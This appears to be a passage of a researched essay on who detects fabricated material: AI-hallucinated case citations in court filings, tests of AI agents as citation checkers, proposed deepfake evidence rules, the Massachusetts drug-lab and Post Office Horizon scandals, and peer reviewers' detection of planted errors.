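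The ABA Journal reports, without naming the decision, that the federal court for the Northern District of Mississippi also faulted lawyers for missing an opponent's fakes. The decision is probably *Billups*, from December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Mississippi Lawyer to Pay $20,000, Take CLE for AI Missteps* (2025) describes what seems to be the same case, in which Judge Sharion Aycock penalised the lawyer who had filed the fabricated citations. In *Lazy and Sanctioned*, Langham (2025) quotes a passage that the *Billups* judge took from an earlier decision. According to that passage, one party can produce a fake brief with a click, while the opponent and the court must check every name, citation and point of law. But a lawyer writing about *Billups* on LexBlog (2026) argued that opponents should be reading the cases they are answering anyway, and that spotting a nonexistent one "shouldn't be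 too much of a lift".

The harshest result for an opponent came in a dispute over a dog. *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, the State Bar of California's materials for a panel discussion, reproduces the opinion in *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (March 2026). Torres had asked a San Diego family court for shared custody of Kyra, a dog that lived with his former partner, Munoz. Munoz's lawyer, a cousin working without pay, relied on *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a 1984 California Supreme Court decision about emotional well-being in custody disputes. Munoz had found the case in an article on Reddit. The volume and page her lawyer cited belong to a criminal case. Torres's lawyer replied without pointing out that *Twigg* was fictional. When the family court ruled against Torres, it told his lawyer to write up the order. Her draft cited *Twigg* and a second nonexistent case, and the court signed it.

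Torres's side first raised the problem after the appeal court had dismissed his appeal and refused once to revive it. Munoz's lawyer then insisted that both cases were valid and gave more invented details about *Twigg*, including a decision date. The appeal court fined the lawyer $5,000. It also agreed with Torres that the family court had erred by relying on fictional cases. But it let the order stand, holding that he had forfeited the complaint because his own lawyer had drafted the order and had not objected to the cases in it.

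Forfeiture rules sensibly stop a lawyer who notices a fake case from keeping quiet until the ruling and then using the fake as a ground of appeal if the client loses. In this case, however, the rule hurt a client who may have known nothing about the fakes and helped the party whose lawyer had introduced them. The decision may not apply to many other cases. The court called the circumstances "highly unusual" and gave particular weight to Torres's lawyer having drafted the order, so it is unclear whether Torres would have forfeited the argument if the lawyer had only stayed silent.

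The appeal court also criticised the family court for signing the order. Under a California standard that took effect in September 2025, judges who use generative AI should take reasonable steps to verify its output. On its face, the standard does not cover an order that a lawyer has drafted. Eight days after its decision, the appeal court added a note that judges and their staff should check the citations in those orders too.

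Later that month, in the immigration case *Dec v. Mullin*, the federal appeals court in Chicago (the Seventh Circuit) dealt with a lawyer who had copied citations from an earlier brief without checking them. EDRM's *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that the opposing lawyer's failure to catch the errors also gave them pause, though "to a lesser degree". The National Law Review notes that the judges imposed no formal duty to audit an adversary's work.

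### Fines for misses or rewards for catches

The ABA Journal describes no decision in which a judge fined a lawyer merely for missing an opponent's fake citations. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the journal that doing so would be "somewhat of a slippery slope" when the lawyer's own submissions are accurate. The written rules support his view, since they concern what lawyers themselves sign, state or offer.

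April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these decisions, expects judges to go on criticising lawyers who miss fake citations. She argues that lawyers owe it to their own clients to check, because zealous advocacy includes carefully reading the cases the other side relies on, and a lawyer who does so will find out which ones don't exist. Wilkinson also thinks that lawyers can no longer check only the citations that look odd, and calls it "a matter of perceived competence".

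Dawson's argument is persuasive when the client needs the check. It is weaker in a case like *Nuvola*, where the client was going to win anyway and might reasonably object to paying for hours of extra reading. The check would then mostly benefit the judge and later courts that might repeat the fake case, so a duty to the client doesn't clearly cover it.

A court can also reward lawyers who catch fakes. In *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026), Judge John Bush of the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, dealt with three appeals arising from a dispute over a city fireworks show. The City suggested in a footnote to its brief that the other side's citations were not genuine. The judges ordered the two lawyers responsible to supply a copy of every case they had cited, but they refused and accused the court of harassment. The judges then checked the citations themselves and found more than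 two dozen fakes and misstatements. They ordered the lawyers to pay the other side's legal fees for all three appeals, twice its other recoverable costs, and $15,000 each to the court.

The order gave the winning side seven days to submit its bills, whereas the defendants in *Noland* missed out on fees partly because they had not submitted theirs. Bush justified the fees by the lawyers' misconduct and the time the City had spent on the appeals, not as a reward for the footnote. Even so, a lawyer who reads *Noland* and *Whiting* together would probably conclude that pointing out fake citations improves the chance of recovering fees.

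Awarding fees only to lawyers who catch the fakes largely avoids Wilkinson's objection, since nobody is fined because of another lawyer's brief. It could also deter fabrication. In the inspection game with a $400 check and $2,000 at stake for the opponent either way, the producer fabricated 10% of the time. If an opponent who caught the fabrication also recovered $20,000 in fees, the rate would fall to 400/24,000, or about 1.7%. The fees also don't depend on a later check, as a fine for missing a fabrication does.

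The calculation assumes that the producer decides to fabricate, but most of the lawyers in these cases said they had trusted what they were given. The aim is then to discourage lawyers from skipping their own checks to save time. Fees also do little for an opponent if the offending lawyer cannot pay, and the *Whiting* order provides for that possibility.

### Who notices first

Some opposing lawyers report fake citations quickly. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras*, the lawyer for a mother seeking a protective order for her son "directly and swiftly" told the trial court about fictitious cases in the father's brief. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* describes two more cases in which opposing lawyers discovered the fakes, *LeTennier* and *Flycatcher*. In *Flycatcher*, they reported 13 fake citations and eight real cases with fictitious quotations.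 In other cases, the judge found the problem first. In one of these, in Mississippi, lawyers on both sides had relied on unverified AI output, according to the ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*.

We can't estimate opponents' success rate from such examples. According to *The Weekly Inference*, from the law firm Steptoe, the largest collection, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, lists more than 1,600 cases worldwide in which courts have flagged AI hallucinations, over 1,100 of them in US courts. It omits fakes that both the opponent and the judge miss, as might have happened in *Torres Campos* if Torres had not appealed. It could also omit cases in which an opponent raised the problem privately and the other lawyer withdrew the brief. So even a complete record of who noticed first in each listed case would not show what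 share of fakes opponents catch.

Planting errors lets researchers measure directly what share is caught. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) used planted errors to test software, but not practising lawyers.

### Testing AI systems as citation checkers

Liu and colleagues combined their own searches with public collections, including Charlotin's, and found over 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations, a number that was growing each year. To test whether better models would solve the problem, they gave the same 92 legal drafting requests to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They then looked up the more than 8,000 case citations the models produced. They counted a citation as hallucinated if no such case existed, or if the name belonged to one case and the volume and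 page to another.

The early GPT-3.5 models hallucinated about 25% of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If such errors occurred independently, a brief with 20 citations would contain at least one fake about 22% of the time at GPT-4o's rate and 74% at GPT-5.1's. These rates leave out real cases cited for points they don't support, so the full error rate would be higher. They also cover only OpenAI's models, the newest of which is about a year old.

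A lower error rate would not necessarily mean less work for opponents. The newer models put more citations in each document and chose less familiar cases, which a lawyer is more likely to have to look up than a landmark decision. Half of the cases GPT-3.5 cited had been cited more than 500 times elsewhere, while the median for one GPT-4o model was 105.

For the main test, the team built a dataset of 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 from federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300, taken from an earlier study, were statements by AI models about what a case had decided. The team checked these by hand and found that only 42 were correct. The table gives the share of each of the five types of error that GPT-5 found when it could search for sources.

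| Type of error | How the researchers planted it | Share found by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Changed the volume, page or series to an implausible one | Over 80% |
| Mismatched name | Combined one real case's name with another's volume and page | Over 80% |
| Wrong page | Cited the right case but the wrong page | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% |
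| Misrepresentation | Changed what the case supposedly decided, or used a model's false statement | 83.2% |

The team kept 390 texts for the final test. GPT-5 worked as an agent that could take up to 30 steps per text, searching legal databases and the web and recording what it had confirmed. It found 84.4% of the planted errors (its recall), compared with 58.2% when it had to answer without searching. But only 40.8% of its flags were correct (its precision). For every 100 planted errors, GPT-5 therefore caught about 84 and raised roughly 120 incorrect flags. Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision and is pulled towards the lower of the two, was 55.0%.

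Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, running the Opus 4.8 model, was more cautious. It found 62.8% of the errors with a precision of 76.1%, or about 63 catches and 20 false accusations per 100 errors. Its F1 score, 68.8%, was the best. A lawyer who intends to look up every flagged citation might prefer GPT-5. But sending GPT-5's list to the judge unchecked would be reckless, and the lawyer could face sanctions, since Rule 11 also covers the filing that makes the accusation.

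Precision would probably be worse on an ordinary brief, where fewer citations are wrong. About a quarter of the citations in the dataset contained an error, and Claude Code wrongly flagged about one sound citation in 15. At the same rates, in a brief with 100 citations, three of them bad, it would catch about two of the bad ones and wrongly flag about six sound ones.

Many false accusations came from gaps in the sources. The test texts included 132 correct citations that a lookup in CourtListener, a free database of court decisions, could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the weaker model, flagged 65.9% of them as hallucinated, treating a failed lookup as evidence of fabrication. GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, because it more often searched elsewhere before deciding.

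Searching further takes effort. GPT-5 used an average of 15.3 steps per text, although half the texts contained no more than two case citations. It reached the 30-step limit on 29.5% of them, and it often repeated searches that had already failed. The longest brief the team collected ran to 193 pages and had over 1,000 citations. A lawyer can easily look up the handful of cases in a short motion, as the LexBlog writer suggests, but checking a brief of that size is much more work, even with an agent's help.

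The agents were already useful in one respect, because they found more than ten citation mistakes that human lawyers had made in the original briefs.

### Access to the cases

Judicial opinions are in the public domain, but they aren't easy to get. Liu and colleagues explain that the official federal system charges by the page, and commercial providers can charge up to $100 for a single query. CourtListener is free but incomplete, and it doesn't show whether a decision is still good law. Official page numbers often come from commercial publishers, which helps explain why GPT-5 caught barely half of the wrong pages. Of the opinions the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers.

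A duty to check would burden some opponents much more than others. In *Nuvola*, the judge mentioned a Westlaw tool that extracts the authorities from an adversary's brief, as evidence that checking can be quick, but Westlaw requires a subscription. Munoz's lawyer in *Torres Campos* told the appeal court that she had no paid legal research service at the time and had been using AI and other online resources instead. People who represent themselves are usually worse off, and courts have noted that many don't know AI can invent cases. If judges expected them to check every citation from a well-funded opponent, these litigants might lose fees or arguments because they couldn't afford to check.

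Judges have better access to court decisions than either side. When the *Whiting* judges could not find a decision that their own court had supposedly issued, they searched the court's archive. But an opponent sometimes knows things that no legal database contains. The lawyers in *Whiting* claimed that the trial judge had imposed earlier sanctions without being asked. The City knew this was false because it had filed the motion for those sanctions.

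Liu and colleagues recommend wider free access to case law, better checking tools, and guidance for people without lawyers. Canada is already closer to this because CanLII, a non-profit database maintained by the country's law societies, offers free judgments from all Canadian courts, with generally complete coverage since 2001. One Canadian tribunal said that checking whether a cited case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Where such a free database exists, a judge could fairly expect either side to run the search.

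## Forged evidence at trial and the opponent's access to the source

Voicemails, laboratory results and company accounts are harder to check than court decisions, which anyone with a decent database can look up. The material that would expose a forgery usually belongs to the party offering the evidence, so the opponent has to get hold of it first.

### How a recording reaches the jury

Suppose a woman sues the company that dismissed her and offers a phone recording in which her manager seems to admit that he fired her for complaining about safety. The manager says he never spoke those words.

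The company's best chance of exposing a forgery comes before the trial, in *discovery*, when each side can demand documents and other material from the other. The company can ask for the original file and the phone, question the woman under oath, and hire an expert to look for signs of editing, but it has to do all this on its own initiative. If she objects that handing over a private phone is excessive, the judge decides how much the company gets to see. NAPCO's *The End of Reality* (2025) puts the price of a digital forensic expert at between a few hundred dollars for hourly advice and several thousand for a project. The company can afford that, but a dismissed worker who suspected the company's security footage was forged might not be able to.

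At trial, the woman must *authenticate* the recording by showing that it is what she says it is. Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires only enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine, and her testimony that she made the recording would normally meet that standard. The company's lawyer can then cross-examine her about where she was, who else had the phone and why the recording starts in the middle of a conversation. The lawyer could not question an anonymous sender this way.

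The company can also ask the judge to exclude the recording because it fails Rule 901 or would be unfairly prejudicial. But if a reasonable juror could believe the recording is genuine, the judge must normally let the jury hear it, even if the judge suspects a forgery. The jury then decides how much weight to give it.

Access to the original file can let an opponent show that evidence was forged. *Deepest Fakes* (Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky, 2026) mentions a British custody case in which a mother used faked audio to make her former husband seem dangerous. His lawyers reportedly exposed it by examining the original file's metadata, the hidden record of how and when software created or changed it.

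Sometimes the judge is the first to suspect a forgery. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield* (2025), the plaintiffs asked a California court to rule for them without a trial. Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected that AI had created or altered nine of their exhibits, according to the ruling quoted in eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). She could compare two suspicious videos of a woman with another exhibit that seemed to show the same woman in real life. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that the woman in the suspicious videos spoke in a monotone, without natural pauses, and that her mouth did not match her words. EDRM also faults the plaintiffs' account because Apple's AI features did not exist before iOS 18 and needed a recent iPhone. The judge ended the case as a punishment. Most of these clues came from poor workmanship,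 though, and a better fake would not have had them.

### When a party says an exhibit is a deepfake

If the company in the example has no proof of tampering, it could still tell the judge that the recording is a deepfake, but the objection would probably fail. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, surveyed judges for the committee that drafts evidence rules. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that an unsupported objection would fail in most of their courtrooms.

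Judges have good reason to be strict, because if a bare accusation forced the other side to prove its evidence genuine, anyone facing a damaging video could make it harder to use. Legal scholars call the benefit that dishonest people get from public awareness of fakes the "liar's dividend". In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), a defence lawyer told the jury without any basis that the plaintiff's videos were manufactured, and the defendant lost its favourable judgment as a result. Canadian guidance for judges is similar. According to *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), courts should neither accept a claim of fakery merely because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration, and should look at the rest of the evidence.

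The American committee that drafts evidence rules has prepared a rule for disputes over alleged deepfakes but has not proposed it. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the draft, Rule 901(c). The party alleging a deepfake must first present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated the item, in whole or in part. If it does, the party offering the item must then convince the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The challenger must normally give notice before trial so that the other side can respond.

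The second step would change the outcome in some close cases. Suppose the company's expert finds an unexplained break in the recording's background noise, and the judge thinks the recording is probably fake but that a juror could reasonably disagree. The jury would usually hear the recording under the ordinary rule, but the judge would exclude it under the draft. A colleague's testimony that the voice sounds like the manager's would ordinarily no longer be enough to get the recording admitted, since a good deepfake could fool the colleague too.

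In inspection-game terms, the draft increases the opponent's reward for a successful check but doesn't make checking any easier. The company needed a good copy of the file and an expert to find the break in the background noise. The draft does not itself give challengers the original file or money for an expert, so those with the least access may never get past the first step. It also creates no duty to detect fabrication, so an opponent who never looks for it loses only the chance to object.

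A separate proposal, Rule 707, concerns evidence that everyone agrees came from AI, such as a program's finding that two works of art are similar. The output may be wrong, and nobody can cross-examine the program. When a human expert testifies, Rule 702 requires sufficient facts, reliable methods and a reliable application of those methods to the case. A party might avoid these requirements by having a technician who knows nothing about the program print out its answer. Rule 707 would prevent this by applying the same standards to AI output offered without an expert.

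After public comments, the drafting committee revised Rule 707. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its answer, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the output would have to give notice. Under a draft note, judges should consider whether the opponent and independent evaluators have access to the system, and whether the opponent knows enough about how it works. Draft Rule 901(c) has no comparable provision, so Rule 707 is the better draft on source access.

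### Where the proposals stand

Neither rule was in force in late 2026. In May, the drafting committee thought the existing rules were adequate for deepfakes, at least for now, and planned to keep Rule 901(c) ready in case that changed. The committee relied partly on the judges' survey. Of the 931 judges who answered, only 15 had dealt with a deepfake issue, and five of those thought rule changes should be considered, according to Starling Lab's *This Isn’t Our First Rodeo* (2026). The survey is weak evidence about how many forgeries reach court, because a judge who admitted a convincing deepfake without anyone objecting would have had nothing to report.

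The committee took Rule 707 further, publishing it in August 2025 and receiving more than 70 written comments (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, *Evidence Rules Agenda Book*, 2026). The Justice Department thought that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs (Williams, *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association disagreed, saying that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In June 2026 the parent committee declined to act on the rule and sent it back for further study, according to a timeline the law firm Proskauer published with Williams's article.

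The drafting committee planned to hear from technical experts at its October meeting in Boston. The day after the meeting date, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported the company's warning. But Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid worries about burdening lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI. The parent committee next meets on January 5, 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *Watch-Only Meeting on Court Evidence Rules Set for May*.

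### Can courts cope with undetectable fakes?

*Deepest Fakes*, published in the George Washington Law Review, considers a future in which fakes cost nothing to make and no expert can tell them from genuine recordings. Diamantis and colleagues think this likely because developers can use each new detector to improve the next generator. For example, soon after researchers found that deepfaked faces blinked unnaturally, new fakes could no longer be detected that way.

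They are nevertheless optimistic about trials. Witnesses have always been able to lie, and photographers could fake images long before computers. They think courts managed because the adversarial process gives jurors the surrounding facts they can use to judge a piece of evidence. In the dismissal case, even without finding a flaw in the file, the company could use calendars or phone location records to show that the manager was somewhere else. It could also ask why the woman never mentioned the recording to friends at the time.

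Some experts thought the drafting committee's decision to wait might be too cautious, according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*. The legal scholar Rebecca Delfino proposed in a 2023 article that judges, not jurors, should decide whether digital recordings are authentic. *Deepest Fakes* treats her proposal as one of several that assume somebody can tell a fake from a real recording. That objection is fair if judges would only watch the same perfect video as jurors, but a judge can demand to know where the video came from before a jury sees it, and jurors may find a vivid recording hard to put out of their minds.

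Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, is closer to the article's position. In the talk that Starling Lab summarises, she says the existing rules are flexible enough and that she knows of no lawyer who has knowingly offered a deepfake. Lawyers who did so would risk their licences. She worries more about the remedy. Cameras that cryptographically record an image's origin can cost $9,000, and if jurors come to expect such records, they may doubt authentic evidence from people with ordinary phones.

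The article is persuasive where an event leaves traces that the opponent can collect. It is less persuasive about a private conversation between two people, or about a defendant who cannot afford an investigator. The comparison with lying witnesses also has limits, because a witness has to appear and answer questions. *Deepest Fakes* reports that no American decision had found a deepfake in the trial record, but its search dates from September 2024, a year before *Mendones*. Courts have so far had little practice with convincing AI forgeries but much more with laboratory reports and computer records, where two scandals show how adversarial testing can fail for years.

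### The Massachusetts drug laboratory

In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered a cocaine conviction that rested partly on sworn certificates from a state laboratory in Boston. The court held, by five votes to four, that admitting the certificates without the analysts' testimony violated the defendant's constitutional right to confront the witnesses against him. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion argued that cross-examination would help weed out fraudulent and incompetent analysts. He accepted that there might be better ways to verify a test, but held that the Constitution guarantees the right to confront the analyst.

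The dissenting judges feared that analysts would spend their days in court instead of at work. Scalia replied that this was unlikely. Around 95% of convictions come from guilty pleas, and defence lawyers often agree not to dispute what a substance is, since live testimony might only draw attention to a damaging result. This was a good answer to the dissent's worry, but it also meant that analysts would rarely be cross-examined.

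Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the same laboratory since 2003, went on falsifying results after the ruling. She identified some samples by sight but recorded that she had tested them, a practice known as "dry labbing". When a colleague's confirmatory test contradicted her, she sometimes added a known drug to the sample so that the next test would agree with her. The second test was meant to check her work, but she could alter the samples it used.

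Most defendants in her cases pleaded guilty, so their lawyers never questioned her. A defendant who wanted to check the laboratory's work had to pay for a new test, and might also have to turn down a plea bargain and risk a much longer sentence. Many defendants may also have assumed, often correctly, that the drugs were real, so a challenge seemed unlikely to help them. Their guilty pleas led to convictions that seemed to confirm her results.

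Some cases went to trial, and Dookhan testified. She falsely claimed under oath to have a master's degree in chemistry. A call to the university would have exposed that lie, but exposing the false test results would have required an independent chemist and access to her notes and the remaining samples. A lawyer who had only a signed certificate had no particular reason to suspect her.

Her colleagues had better information because they could see how many samples she processed, which in 2004 was more than three times the typical number. Some raised concerns. A supervisor reviewed her paperwork in 2010 but did not retest samples. In June 2011, laboratory staff discovered that she had taken 90 samples from the evidence room without signing them out. She had then forged a colleague's initials in the log to cover it up. Managers took her off testing, but prosecutors did not learn of the breach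 for months. The state police took over the laboratory in the summer of 2012 and investigated, and she confessed that August. She pleaded guilty in 2013 and was sentenced to three to five years.

Overturning the convictions took longer. In 2014 the state's highest court made it easier for defendants to prove that misconduct had affected their cases, but each still had to show a reasonable probability that they would have refused the plea bargain had they known about the misconduct. Few had lawyers to bring such claims. In 2017 the court required prosecutors to identify the convictions they could still defend with other evidence, and the prosecutors gave up nearly all the convictions. The court dismissed more than 21,000 cases that April.

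The Supreme Court later strengthened the right to confront analysts in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), holding that prosecutors cannot get around the right by having a second expert tell the jury what an absent analyst reported. According to Furman, lower courts are divided on whether the second expert may still rely on the report without disclosing it. The ruling helps only defendants who go to trial.

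### The Post Office's computer records

In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office held the subpostmaster, the self-employed person running the branch, responsible. It often prosecuted the subpostmaster too, in cases where it was also the investigator and the alleged victim. By 2015, courts had convicted more than 900 people in cases involving Horizon data, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought.

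English law made the records easy to use as evidence. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, thought this impractical for complex systems, and Parliament repealed the requirement. Courts then applied an older presumption that machines are working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If the defendant produced such evidence, the prosecution had to prove that the computer was reliable.

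This looks reasonable when both sides can examine the machine, but a subpostmaster saw only the branch's terminal and printouts, while Fujitsu kept the error logs and the Post Office controlled the investigation. To challenge the records, a defendant therefore needed evidence of a fault, and finding it required records held by the other side. Draft Rule 901(c) could put a challenger in the same position, since it also requires the challenger to present evidence before the other side has to prove anything.

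The Post Office accused Seema Misra of stealing more than £74,000 from her branch in Surrey, and her lawyers tried to contest the records. They hired a computer expert and repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon's faults, but the judge allowed the trial to go ahead in October 2010 without much of it. A Fujitsu engineer testified in support of the system. Days before the trial, Post Office lawyers had received a note about a bug that caused discrepancies in branch accounts, but did not disclose it. The jury convicted Misra, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

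Most defendants had less help than she did. Lee Castleton, whom the Post Office sued over a shortfall of about £25,000, could not afford a lawyer and represented himself. He lost in 2007, and the court ordered him to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000. Others pleaded guilty to false accounting, often after the Post Office offered to drop a theft charge. As in Massachusetts, a guilty plea ended any inquiry into whether the evidence was accurate.

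The imbalance changed when 555 claimants sued together in *Bates v Post Office*, with a commercial funder paying for the case. They obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors, which the Post Office had resisted disclosing, and many records of how engineers had dealt with faults. Their expert could now compare a branch's losses with bugs that Fujitsu had recorded at the time. Richard Roll, a former Fujitsu engineer, also described how staff could change branch accounts remotely, and Fujitsu witnesses had to revise what they had said about such access.

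In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls and that its original version was not remotely robust. The claimants had already settled for £57.75 million. Legal and funding costs took most of that and left each claimant roughly £20,000, which suggests that proving the faults cost far more than any single subpostmaster could afford. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Misra's, because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability and disclose what it knew. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

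The statute left the presumption in place. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to replace it. The ministry suggested exempting routine material, such as text messages and photographs, from any new test. This would avoid the main problem with section 69, which had required proof even for computers that nobody doubted. The consultation closed that April and did not itself change the law.

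Dookhan fabricated evidence deliberately, while Horizon produced false records through faults that the Post Office failed to disclose, but the defendants faced much the same difficulties. They had a formal right to challenge the evidence, but many gave it up under threat of a heavier sentence, and those who went to trial could not see the records that mattered. The state and the Post Office could pay for repeated prosecutions, whereas each defendant had to pay for an investigation whose results would have helped hundreds of others. The investigation became affordable in *Bates* once a funder and 555 people shared the cost.

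### Does cross-examination expose lies?

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the greatest legal engine ever invented for discovering truth. Researchers have found less support for this claim than its fame suggests, partly because they seldom know for certain which real witnesses lied.

DNA exonerations help with this problem because they reveal which trials went wrong. For *Invalid Forensic Science Testimony and Wrongful Convictions* (2009), Brandon Garrett and Peter Neufeld read the transcripts of 137 trials in which forensic analysts testified for the prosecution and DNA later cleared the defendant. In 60% of them, an analyst had drawn conclusions that the science did not support. Defence lawyers rarely cross-examined the analysts about these statements and rarely had experts of their own. The sample includes only wrongful convictions, so it leaves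 out any trials in which good questioning prevented one. It does show that an analyst's presence in court does not guarantee a serious challenge.

Watching a witness under pressure is also an unreliable way to detect lies. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of many experiments and found that people told lies from truths correctly about 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Hostile questioning can also make testimony less accurate, as Tim Valentine and Katie Maras (2011) found when adults who had watched a filmed crime were later cross-examined about it. An honest witness who gives way under pressure may therefore be mistaken for a liar.

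Questioning works better when the questioner already has independent evidence. *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews* (Hartwig and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which 82 police trainees each interviewed a mock suspect who might have stolen a wallet. Half the trainees had learned to hold back the evidence until the suspect had committed to a story. They judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the untrained group, although both groups had the same case file. The interviewers were police trainees and the suspects were students, so the figures may not carry over to lawyers and practised experts. But the claimants' lawyers in *Bates* could do something similar once they had the error logs, while Misra's lawyers could not because they lacked them.

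## Peer review, where few are assigned to look for fraud

A scientist who makes up measurements faces no cross-examination before publishing them. A journal's editor decides whether to publish a paper, usually after asking a few specialists, called *peer reviewers*, to read it. Journals mostly don't ask reviewers to check whether the results are real, but readers often assume that reviewers do this, because they may be the only outsiders who study the paper closely before publication.

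### The reviewer's job

A reviewer receives the manuscript and any supplementary files, but usually not the raw data. According to the editorial *From novice to expert* (2025), journals typically ask reviewers whether the researchers addressed their question rigorously, whether the design is sound and whether the discussion claims more than the data support. A reviewer can answer these questions while assuming that the experiment happened. Rafal Marszalek, an editor at *Scientific Reports*, says in the interview *Peer Review Week 2022* that "we have to trust that researchers did what they say they did."

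The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journals on misconduct. Under COPE's *Ethical Guidelines for Peer Reviewers* (2017), reviewers should ask for missing material and find out at the start whether the journal expects them to review raw data. If they suspect misconduct, they should tell the editor but not investigate it themselves unless the journal asks for more help. This restriction protects authors from amateur inquiries and rumours. It also means that reviewers must report suspicions but don't have to look for fabrication, much like the lawyers who must report misconduct only once they know of it.

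The guidelines also tend to exclude the people with the best motive to find fault. A competitor whose own theory is at stake would be most like an opponent in a lawsuit, but COPE asks reviewers to declare competing interests and to decline if they cannot be unbiased. Journals have reason to be wary of rivals. *Peer review* (Smith, 2006), an essay by a former editor of the *BMJ*, describes how a reviewer, Vijay Soman, wrote a critical report on a paper, copied some of the paper's paragraphs and submitted them to another journal as his own work. Investigators later found that Soman had also invented data and patients.

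Reviewers gain little from a careful search. In a longer version of the essay, Smith (2020) says that *BMJ* reviewers spent an average of just over two hours on a paper. The journal was unusual in paying them, but it paid £50 to people who could charge more than £100 an hour. Most reviewers elsewhere work without training or reward, according to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* (2015). A reviewer who misses a fabrication normally loses nothing, so the inspection game predicts that few will spend a day looking for one. Some reviewers still raise the alarm. In one case recorded by COPE, a reviewer warned a journal of possible fraud soon after receiving a clinical trial report.

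### Experiments with planted errors

Three experiments from medical journals measured what reviewers notice. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *BMJ* had already accepted, inserted eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on two of the weaknesses on average. The researchers hid the authors' names from some reviewers and asked some to sign their reports, but neither change affected how many weaknesses they found. Signing makes a reviewer easier to embarrass, but it doesn't create a penalty for missing a weakness.

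In the same year, Baxt and colleagues sent reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment with ten major and thirteen minor errors. The 203 who reviewed it missed about two thirds of the major errors, and about two thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results did not support the conclusions. Spencer (2013) recounts in *The problem with peer review in scientific publishing* that the minor errors included fabricated references. Spencer also writes that 41% of reviewers advised acceptance, but this seems to include those who asked for revisions. Only 15 wanted to accept the paper as it stood, while 67 asked for changes and 117 advised rejection.

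The largest of the three experiments also tested training. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues randomly assigned 607 *BMJ* reviewers to a workshop, a self-taught package or no training, and sent them three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, before any training, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. According to a summary by ASAPbio, a scientific publishing non-profit, the trained groups found more errors than the untrained group soon after training, but the advantage had disappeared six months later. Smith and his colleagues thought the gain too small to matter. Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

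Reviewers probably noticed more flaws than the counts show, because someone who finds a fatal flaw may not bother to list the others. A single flaw was often enough for rejection. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected Schroter's papers had spotted the biased way of assigning patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject them.

These counts probably overstate how often reviewers would catch fabricated data, because the researchers planted flaws that an attentive reader could find in the manuscript. Someone who invents a dataset can also invent a well-designed trial to go with it, leaving the reviewer nothing to notice unless the numbers are implausible. The fabricated references in Baxt's manuscript are closer to fabricated data, but a reviewer could check them in a library.

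Real reviews show the same problem, though less precisely. *The effectiveness of peer review in identifying issues leading to retractions* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines 260 reviews of 160 papers that journals later retracted. In 73.8% of the reviews, the reviewer mentioned nothing related to the eventual reason for retraction, and only 8.1% of the reviews amounted to a recommendation to reject. About a third of reviewers had raised some concern about the data when the data were at fault, compared with one in eight for references.

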